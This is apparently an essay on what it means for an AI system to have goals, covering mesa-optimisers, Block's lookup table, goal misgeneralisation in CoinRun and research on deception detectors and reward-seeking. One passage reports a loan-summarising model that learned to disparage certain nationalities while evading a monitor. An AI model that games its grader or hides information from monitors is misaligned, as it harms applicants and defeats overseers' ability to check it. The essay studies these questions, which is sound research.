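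The difficulty of working with a long conversation does not fully explain the lower scores on the larger tasks. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it remained well short of its estimated potential.

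The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is careless in both, the experimenters will underestimate its capability and give it too high a score. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may be pursuing something other than the goal in its instructions. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, and a model that has learned to do so has a reason not to measure a block ten times. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the stated goal. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested. The experiments also left out models trained to reason at length, because these often invented the environment's replies.

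For safety, unstated goals matter at least as much as stated ones. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, since a system with other aims may be helpful because it serves those aims. The paper therefore combines tests of behaviour under controlled perturbations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read chosen information from a network's internal activity.

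## What it means for a goal to be inside a system

Someone who says that a goal is inside a system could mean several things, some much stronger than others. For a mouse that reliably finds the cheese in a maze, the weakest claim is that its brain contains information about the cheese, which a researcher could read with a probe. A stronger claim is that the mouse uses this information to choose its turns. The strongest is that its brain has three separable parts: a goal, which specifies cheese; a world model, which predicts where each turn leads; and a planner, which uses both to choose a route.

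A system can contain information that doesn't affect its actions. A camera image of the maze shows where the cheese is, so a probe might find the cheese's position in a network that receives the image, even if the network turns the mouse right at every wall. To show that a system uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the actions change. If the mouse was going to turn left, and it turns right after the researcher overwrites "left" with "right" in the network, the network was using that information.

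Even this experiment finds only a belief about where the cheese is. Fixed wiring from the cheese detector to the legs would give the same result, even if no separate part of the brain specified cheese as the goal. To find the goal itself, the researcher has to find a state that can be replaced to make the mouse head for water instead. The strongest claim requires everything else to keep working after the replacement. The mouse should still predict where each passage leads, and should find sensible routes to the water that it has never taken. This test is stricter than Flint's retargetability, which requires only that some tiny change gives the system a new target.

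The essay *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* adopts a version of the strongest claim. It counts a system as mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The goal should take up a fairly compact part of the system, and the process should work in a broad range of environments. The essay leaves out far-sightedness, which often appears in behavioural accounts, because a single number can determine how much a planner discounts later rewards. A short-sighted planner and a far-sighted one could therefore behave very differently while having almost the same mechanism.

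Real systems may not fit on one scale. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, and allows a system to have each to a different degree. A sponge larva cannot plan and has only a precursor to a nervous system, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor. Chai and Railton count the larva as a limited agent, but not a grain of sand that a current carries along a similar path.

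### Optimisers as systems that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal structure. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimiser because it performs no search, although its designer did.

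A training algorithm searches for neural network settings that score well on a base objective, which the programmers chose. The resulting network may consist of rules of thumb, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of that search its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training, rather than one the programmers wrote. The program TreeQN looks ahead through a tree of possible states because its designers built it to do so. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training could produce a similar procedure in a network that nobody designed to plan.

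*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes a system's mesa-objective, which the system itself uses to choose what to do, from its behavioural objective, which is what a perfect method of inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, in the same trivial sense that Dennett's lectern has desires, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't use an objective to choose anything.

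Some systems meet this definition or Flint's but not both. The tree in the sealed block of soil meets Flint's because it tends towards a set of target configurations from many starting points. But Hubinger and colleagues regard plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected, so the tree is not an optimiser by their definition. A spellchecker that compares a misspelt word with every word in its dictionary and suggests the closest one is an optimiser by their definition. It does not meet Flint's, because if the writer rejects the suggestion, the spellchecker does nothing to get it back into the document.

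It is unclear how explicit the objective has to be. Flint's square-root program calculates the slope of its objective at every step but never the objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, and many of these follow slopes in the same way, so the square-root program presumably qualifies. Since it has no world model, their definition would then require less than the three separable parts.

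Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The spellchecker is a reason to doubt that search is sufficient for pursuing a goal. Search may not be necessary either, since AlphaGo's policy network can choose strong moves without looking ahead.

### Two maze walkers and two automata

A maze solver may rely on good heuristics or carry out a depth-first search, which follows one passage as far as it goes, then returns to the last junction with an untried passage and takes that one. Suppose one walker keeps a hand on the right-hand wall and remembers nothing. Another does a depth-first search, records every junction it visits, and always tries the rightmost untried passage first. In a maze without loops, both follow the same path, including dead ends, until they reach the exit. In a maze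 with loops, the wall-follower may circle a free-standing block forever, while the searcher recognises a junction it has already visited and turns back.

We can change either walker's goal by replacing the test for the exit, which ends its walk, with a test for the fountain. In a maze without loops, each walker will then find the fountain. A goal can therefore be easy to separate from the rest of a system even if the system does no planning.

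*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws an analogy with finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, change state after each symbol, and accept or reject the whole string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if at least one series of choices would end in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts exactly the same strings.

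A nondeterministic automaton with 21 states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose twentieth symbol from the end is a 1. It guesses which 1 is twentieth from the end, then counts the remaining 19 symbols. A deterministic automaton must track the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states.

The essay calls a machine behaviourally nondeterministic if the simplest description of what it accepts is nondeterministic, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are. A million-state machine that emulates the 21-state nondeterministic one is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Similarly, "it pursues this goal" could be the shortest description of a system's behaviour even if no part of the system represents the goal.

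One commenter doubted that any real mechanism could be nondeterministic. A computer can run the 21-state automaton by keeping a list of the states the automaton could be in and updating the list with a few rules, but that procedure is deterministic. It is more useful to contrast a machine that computes its next state from a few rules with one that looks it up in a table of about two million entries.

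### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that only looks up its replies. He used it to argue against a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This is roughly the capacity measured by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

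Suppose the test lasts an hour. Programmers list every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this process until the hour ends.

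Block's argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. People can type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so a complete list of the sensible ones is logically possible.
2. A machine with this list would respond sensibly to anything the judge typed, so it would have the capacity that the behaviourist identifies with intelligence.
3. The machine would have no intelligence, because its processing is too simple. The intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.
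4. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.
5. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the internal processing that produces it.

Block supports the third premise mostly with cases in which good performance is misleading. In one, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, but only because he copies each one's moves against the other. Block thinks a machine with the same tape would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident, so the programmers are not essential to his argument.

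Block extends the argument from conversation to action. If a robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a suitable response to every sequence of inputs. A robot using this list could fetch cheese from any maze, go round obstacles and recover from pushes without calculating anything about mazes.

Block concludes only that at least one sort of processing, searching a huge list, isn't intelligent. He doesn't require every intelligent system to work like a human. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information very differently, and says that it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence.

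The most obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block takes a rough estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. Block answers the objection about length by saying that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

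Dennett makes size part of the definition of intelligence. In a 1978 response to an early version of Block's paper, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search. An exponential explosion occurs when each extra step multiplies the resources a task needs, as each extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations on Block's tape. Dennett later dismissed the whole example as "Ned Block's Giant Lookup Table fantasy", in a passage that *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes.

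Block raises three objections to the amended definition. First, accepting it means accepting his conclusion, because it sets a condition on internal processing. Second, it is ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail. Third, it does not exclude other doubtful cases, such as a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body, which could run for a year without any explosion by solving the same equations repeatedly.

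Block has shown that behaviour does not logically guarantee any particular kind of processing. Dennett conceded this, but it does little to weaken his view, because his criterion for belief already constrained what is inside a believer. He can still treat versatile behaviour as strong evidence against a lookup table in any machine that anyone could build. Theorems about limits on description length make this reply more precise.

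Other critics reject different steps. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, attacks the third premise. If scientists had a computational model of a human mind, they could use automatic rules to convert it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think them up. McDermott argues that we should attribute to the converted program whatever mental states we would attribute to the original.

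Suppose engineers convert a robot's cheese-fetching planner into a table that lists a move for each situation. Each entry comes from the planner, and someone with enough time could work out from the entries that the moves lead to cheese. But the table has no separate entry for the goal. To make the robot fetch water instead, someone would have to rewrite the move for every situation in which the two goals require different moves. This is true of the table's structure whether or not the table is intelligent.

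### Whether hidden differences matter

A commenter on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* takes the view that if two systems would do the same thing in every possible situation, any difference between them is irrelevant. This is hard to dispute for someone who cares only about what a system will do, because the two systems are equally safe and equally useful.

But nobody observes every possible situation. A robot that sees one of two signs at each of 30 junctions can meet 2³⁰, or about a billion, different sequences of signs. An observer who watches a million different sequences has seen about 0.1% of them. Two robots that behaved identically on all of those could still differ on the rest, and knowing whether each robot contains a planner or a table could help the observer predict how they would differ. The commenter accepts this, and says different mechanisms are a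 problem because they can behave alike in training and testing environments but not elsewhere.

Two systems that behave identically can still differ in other ways. *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a program that multiplies two whole numbers up to 100, either by calculating the product each time or by looking it up in a table of 10,000 entries.

- **Cost:** The table takes up more memory but saves calculation at run time. A version for numbers up to 1,000 would need a million entries, while the calculating program might not need to change.
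- **Damage:** Corrupting the entry for 7 × 8 spoils one answer. Corrupting the rule for carrying digits spoils many.
- **Modification:** A programmer can make the calculating program add 1 to every product by inserting one instruction. Changing the table itself to give the same answers means changing 10,000 entries.

A defender of the objection could reply that damage and modification are also situations, so the two programs were never equivalent in every situation. This is fair, but we can describe "corrupt the carrying rule" as a situation only if we already know that the program has a carrying rule. If equivalence covers interventions on internal parts, it cannot be a reason to ignore those parts.

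Timing raises a similar problem. McDermott points out that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A table that printed both answers equally fast could be told apart from a person, so to match one it would have to store a suitable delay for every character. Whether a table without the delays behaves the same as a person depends on whether we count timing as behaviour.

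### What it takes to have a belief or desire

How much internal structure matters also depends on what beliefs and desires are. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies several philosophical theories to language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. Its main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. A program records each agent's observations in a text file, selects the relevant ones and gives them to the language model, which writes a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

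Dispositionalism holds that having a belief or desire means being disposed to act in certain ways. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this version, the Smallville agent wants the party to happen because of what it does and would do to make it happen. Some dispositionalists also require conscious experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, would treat a system with the right behaviour and thought processes but no experience as a borderline believer.

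Interpretationism, the view of Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by attributing them. The agent also qualifies on this view, because little apart from the party connects its many conversations. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, worries that Dennett's emphasis on interpretation makes agency depend on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an intentional agent.

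Representationalism requires an internal state that stands for the content of the belief or desire and has the right effects on behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Smallville agents meet this requirement too, because the sentences in their files have meanings and help cause the agents' behaviour. The agents also fit Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language.

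That conclusion applies to the whole agent, not to the language model alone. A researcher can test whether the agent uses the stored goal by deleting the sentence about the party and seeing whether the agent stops planning it. The language model contains no such file, so a researcher looking for beliefs or goals in the model itself has to examine its internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* investigates internal representations separately from dispositions to act, which allows for a model that has one without the other.

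### When a prompt changes the answer

Suppose a language model gives Canberra as the capital of Australia. A user then asks for a story set in 2150, after the government has moved to Perth, and in the story the model gives Perth as the capital.

For a dispositionalist, this answer alone does not show that the model has changed its belief, because a person who believes that the capital is Canberra could write the same story. Whether the belief has changed depends on how the model behaves more widely. If it then books a real diplomat a flight to Perth, it no longer has the usual dispositions of someone who believes that the capital is Canberra. If small changes in wording make it switch back and forth, it may have no settled belief.

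An interpretationist looks for the description that best predicts a system's behaviour. "It believes that the capital is Canberra and is writing fiction" may predict the model well across many conversations, while "it believes that the capital is Perth" may work within one. The interpretationist could also attribute beliefs to the model together with its prompt, as if each prompt produced a different believer. If two descriptions predict equally well, Dennett would say there may be no further fact about which is right.

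A representationalist asks what the prompt changed inside the model. If it changed the state that guides the model's answers about Australia generally, the model's belief has changed. If that state still represents Canberra as the capital and only the output is different, the model is playing a role or lying. This is a clear question to investigate, but it assumes that a single state guides those answers. Researchers have begun to test such assumptions with probes.

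Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show why the distinction matters in practice. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. But prompts sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be honest both times. If the prompt asks the model to play a deceptive character, it is also unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is only following instructions.

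The same ambiguity affects goals. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to hide the information from the monitor, or training may have given it a reflex to write critically about those nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

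They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. Continuing to whine when the owner is clearly sceptical suggests a learned response. In the loan case, researchers could tell the model that the monitor now penalises critical language. A model that was planning to get past the monitor would have a reason to change its tactics, while one acting on reflex would probably carry on.

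### One goal, many mechanisms

Different mechanisms can give a system the same goal. A heating system's target of 20 degrees might be the position of a screw, a number in memory or a pattern in a table of responses. Dennett compares this to the different devices that can do a spark plug's job in an engine. He also warns that we can learn very little about how a complex intentional system is organised from how a simple one is organised.

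It is hard to show that a system has no goal inside it. A researcher who searches a network for a stored target and finds nothing may have looked for the wrong sort of thing, since the network could spread the same information across thousands of connections. But if any arrangement that produces the right behaviour counts as containing the goal, then saying that a system contains a goal adds nothing to saying that it behaves as if it had one. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance what role the goal must play, for example that changing one part will redirect the system's actions and leave its predictions intact. Many mechanisms could pass that test, but a lookup table would fail it.

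### Goals that depend on the surroundings

Even a complete description of a system's insides may not settle what its goal is. Suppose a mouse's brain contains a detector that responds to anything yellow, and the mouse runs towards whatever sets it off. In a laboratory where cheese is the only yellow thing, we would naturally say the mouse wants cheese. In a laboratory where the only yellow things are plastic blocks, a mouse with an identical brain runs to the blocks. If the first mouse's goal is cheese and the second's is not, the difference must come from their surroundings or their histories.

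Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. The program would earn the same reward in every training maze whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. An experimenter can distinguish these goals by adding blue doors and red objects that are not doors, or by examining what the program's internal states respond to. We can likewise tell from the mouse's brain that the mouse responds to yellow, whatever we call its goal.

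In other cases, what is inside the system does not fully determine its goal. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone swapped you with your double while you were both thirsty, neither of you would notice. Yet you had wanted water, and your double had wanted the other liquid. Dennett's thermostat, which is connected to one particular boiler, is a simpler example. Externalism is the view that content depends partly on the surroundings.

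Externalism can be reconciled with the claim by Hubinger and colleagues that a mesa-objective depends entirely on a system's internal workings, if we distinguish the system's calculation from what that calculation refers to. Inspecting a network may show that it chooses the plan with the highest predicted value of some internal variable. What that variable corresponds to in the world depends on the sensors that feed it and on the surroundings. We can predict which way the mouse will run if we know that it responds to yellow and where the yellow things are. But we can't say whether it achieved its goal by reaching a yellow plastic block until we decide whether that goal was cheese.

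## What behaviour leaves open when conditions change

A mouse that responds to anything yellow and a mouse that responds only to cheese behave alike as long as cheese is the only yellow thing around. An observer who has watched either of them in a hundred mazes can say that it wants cheese and predict the next run correctly. The prediction may fail if someone leaves a yellow block in the maze. People who worry about advanced AI mostly care about cases like this, because the disasters they fear would happen in conditions that no system has met.

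### Shah's argument and a reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that the intentional stance cannot be the foundation of an argument about AI risk. The steps are roughly these:

1. Arguments for AI risk predict that a system will do something after deployment that it has never done before, and that this will lead to human extinction.
2. People usually justify the prediction by saying that the system will be goal-directed and have the wrong goal.
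3. Suppose "goal-directed" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour. The evidence for this comes from situations that people have already observed.
4. None of those situations involved human extinction.
5. A good fit in those situations therefore gives no reason, by itself, to expect the stance to keep working in a situation that does.

Shah concludes that the case for risk needs further support, which could come from details of how the system works, trends across earlier systems, or an analysis of which kinds of behaviour training tends to produce.

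An older version of the argument starts from the fact that every policy maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) restates the point that goal-directedness cannot imply danger if its definition fits all behaviour, because plenty of behaviour poses no danger to humanity.

Defenders of the intentional stance reply that we can define an agent as a system whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, even when conditions change. For these predictions to succeed, the attributed beliefs and desires will probably have to correspond to whatever causes the behaviour, so anyone making them needs further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. On this view, the stance defines what an agent is, and the assumptions about mechanism explain why a particular system will keep behaving like one.

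Shah's main point, that past fit does not explain future fit, still holds under this reply. Dennett's definition also holds, since a system can be predictable in new conditions even if nobody has evidence of this yet. But on the wider definition, calling a system an agent already asserts that the stance will work in new conditions, so the label cannot also be the reason for believing it.

Past success is some evidence of success in new conditions, and step 5 is too strong if it denies this. A mouse that has found the cheese in a hundred mazes of different shapes will probably find it in a maze with a new shape. Past success is much weaker evidence when the new conditions change something that never varied before, such as which objects are yellow. Past behaviour is similarly weak evidence of what an AI system will do when it finds itself unsupervised for the first time.

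### Separating a goal from the way a system pursues it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even knowing what a system would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine what it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of a policy into two parts. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the system's skill, mistakes and biases. The pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They had in mind a machine trying to learn what a human wants, but the proof does not depend on whose policy it is.

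They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is one line long because a planner can ignore its reward function and always produce π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any goal, if we assume a suitable way of pursuing that goal or failing to. The table applies their constructions to a mouse that always takes the shortest route to the cheese.

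| Planner | Reward function | What the pair amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best route | Cheese is good | The mouse wants cheese and is good at getting it |
| Chooses the worst route | Cheese is bad | The mouse wants to avoid cheese and always fails |
| Ignores the reward function | Everything is worth 0 | The mouse wants nothing and moves in this way regardless |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the mouse in fact makes, 0 for any other | The mouse wants to make exactly these moves |
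| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the mouse in fact makes, 0 for any other | The mouse hates these moves and always picks what it hates most |

We can use a yellow block to test whether a mouse is after cheese or yellow things, but no experiment of that kind can distinguish the five pairs in this table, because they all produce the same moves in every maze.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Orseau and colleagues did this when they gave a short goal more weight than a long list of turns, but they had already fixed the planner by assuming that an agent usually chooses the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner open, and measure the complexity K of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Anyone who has a fitting pair can calculate the policy by applying p to R, so no fitting pair can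 be much simpler than the policy. And anyone who has the policy can build each of the last three pairs in the table with a few extra instructions. Those pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any pair could be:

K(one of the last three pairs) ≤ K(simplest fitting pair) + c

where c is a small constant. The pair in which the mouse wants to avoid cheese differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so it is about equally simple.

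The compactness of "take the shortest route to the cheese" does not rule out the strange pairs, because the same phrase can be used to describe them. For example, the reward function in the fourth row can be written as "1 for each step along the shortest route to the cheese". Simplicity can show that there is a pattern in the mouse's behaviour, but not which part of the pattern is the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the strange ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account of human goals would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible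 pair is the single character 0. It seems fair to assume, as they do, that a reasonable language can express operations like reversing a sign with little code.

Every pair predicts the same behaviour from an undisturbed mouse, so someone who only wants to predict that behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the mouse, because a helper who accepted the second row would take the cheese away. It also matters if the planner changes. If the mouse became better at getting what it wants, it would still run to the cheese according to the first row, but would start running away according to the second. An experiment could test this, but the experimenter would first have to decide which part of the mouse was the planner.

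People often agree about what goals to attribute to one another. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation and simplicity alone. Dennett's procedure has such assumptions built in, so a predictor who follows it never seriously considers the possibility that a mouse hates cheese. The assumptions work well for mice and people, but we have less reason to trust the ones about basic desires when the system is an unfamiliar kind of AI.

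### Predicting a rational agent whose goal is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) grant the observer almost everything that the previous arguments questioned. They assume that the system maximises expected utility, and that the observer knows the utility function and can record the utility of each outcome. The system's world model remains unknown.

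They describe the world model as a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on hidden factors. The equations only have to track the system's behaviour, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about what is inside it. (Whether competent behaviour requires an internal world model is a separate question.)

A system is grounded in an environment if it has correct beliefs about the effects of every decision there. In symbols,

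P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

where P̂ stands for the system's beliefs, P for the true probabilities and V for all the variables. Being grounded in one environment does not guarantee correct beliefs about another. An observer who wants to predict what the system will do after a change must therefore consider every world model that agrees with the old data. The system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision as worse than some alternative under all of these models, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

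In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not, and the system tries to maximise the average of Y. Blood pressure, Z, is also 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and a patient's type is hidden from both the system and the observer. Someone then proposes to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. Each pair of figures in the table gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

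| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training | Outcomes with pressure fixed at 1, model A | Outcomes with pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models match the training data exactly, and a system with either model gives treatment 1 in training. Once the second drug fixes the blood pressure, a system with model A still prefers treatment 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, while a system with model B switches to treatment 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. Their predictions can differ for the other 60% of patients because nobody has seen how those patients respond when their blood pressure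 is 1.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. Suppose an intervention fixes some variables at the values z, and the system sees the information c before it decides. Among the observed cases of a decision d, let q(d) be the proportion in which the variables already had the values z, and r(d) the proportion in which they had those values and the system also saw c. Let m(d) be the average utility in the cases that r(d) counts. Given the data, the lowest and highest expected utilities that d could have after the intervention are

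lowest(d) = m(d) · r(d) / [r(d) + 1 − q(d)]

highest(d) = [m(d) · r(d) + 1 − q(d)] / [r(d) + 1 − q(d)]

The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if the lowest possible value of some other decision d is above the highest possible value of d*. The observer has evidence only from cases where the variables already had the values z. The remaining cases, a proportion 1 − q(d), could have any outcome, so the first formula assigns them all a utility of 0 and the second assigns them all a utility of 1. The denominators allow for the possibility that the intervention puts all of those cases into the situation c.

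The medical system receives no information about individual patients, so both denominators equal 1. The worst case for treatment 1 is 0.4, from types 1 and 4. The best case for treatment 0 is 0.8, with 0.2 from type 4 and 0.6 from the patients whose blood pressure was 0. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. The same test for treatment 1 gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8, so the observer cannot rule it out either.

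The result would be different if 95% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and among these treatment 1 worked for 90% and treatment 0 for 20%. Treatment 1 would then have a success rate of at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and treatment 0 at most 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.24, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. How much an observer can infer from past behaviour about behaviour under an intervention depends heavily on how often the new conditions occurred without intervention in training.

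When the inequality fails, it can help to observe the system in environments where experimenters have fixed some of the variables. Observing more patients in the same environment does not help, because the two models would make the same predictions about them as well. If the observer knows only that blood pressure will behave differently, but not how, no amount of past data can rule out either treatment.

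This result covers an ideal case. It assumes that the system will still maximise expected utility after the change, so it does not supply the reason Shah asks for. It also shows that such a reason would not be enough to predict what the system will do. The observer has to know the results of every decision as well, so the system must sometimes try treatments it would normally avoid.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues a substitute for the known utility. Suppose that whenever the patient does well by the official measure, the system's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lower limits on the two differences then fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the relationship between the measures is unknown, both limits fall to −1, the lowest possible value, so past behaviour does not constrain the system's preference between the treatments.

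### The agent that ran past the coin

People who train a system know what they rewarded, but the system may have learned to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in agents trained by reinforcement learning. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably in new conditions but pursues something other than the rewarded goal. This differs from a failure of capabilities to generalise, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

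The best-known case involves CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level and called for different behaviour only in the new ones.

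A success rate alone can hide this, because the agent often hits the coin by accident on its way to the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Varying the training levels in this way works when designers know which two goals they need to separate.

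Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, much like the mouse that runs to anything yellow. They rewarded another agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

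"Go right" may not have been the CoinRun system's only goal. The system had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which predicted the reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. An actor aiming for those positions would have stopped there even when the experimenters made the wall permeable, but this one went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The actor behaved as if its goal was to go right, which did not match the critic's values, and neither matched the goal of getting the coin.

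CoinRun partly answers Shah's worry, because the intentional stance kept working when the levels changed, provided the observer attributed the right goal. But nothing in the training levels showed which goal that was. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to deal with this uncertainty by considering all the goals consistent with the training rewards and assuming that training picks one at random. It can then apply existing results about how often goals give an agent a reason to seek power. But Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour each time they repeated training with a different random seed, which suggests that training strongly favours some of the compatible goals, and anyone making an argument about risk would have to specify which ones.

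Langosco and colleagues note that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, the learned internal search that Hubinger and colleagues describe. An agent could run past the coin because it represents the end of the level and plans a route there, or because it has learned to press "right" and jump when something is in the way.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It may be similarly unclear whether a language model is trying to do what its developers want or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during training. The two goals lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, and experimenters cannot separate them by moving the grader, as they could with an object in a game level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026),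 a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader.

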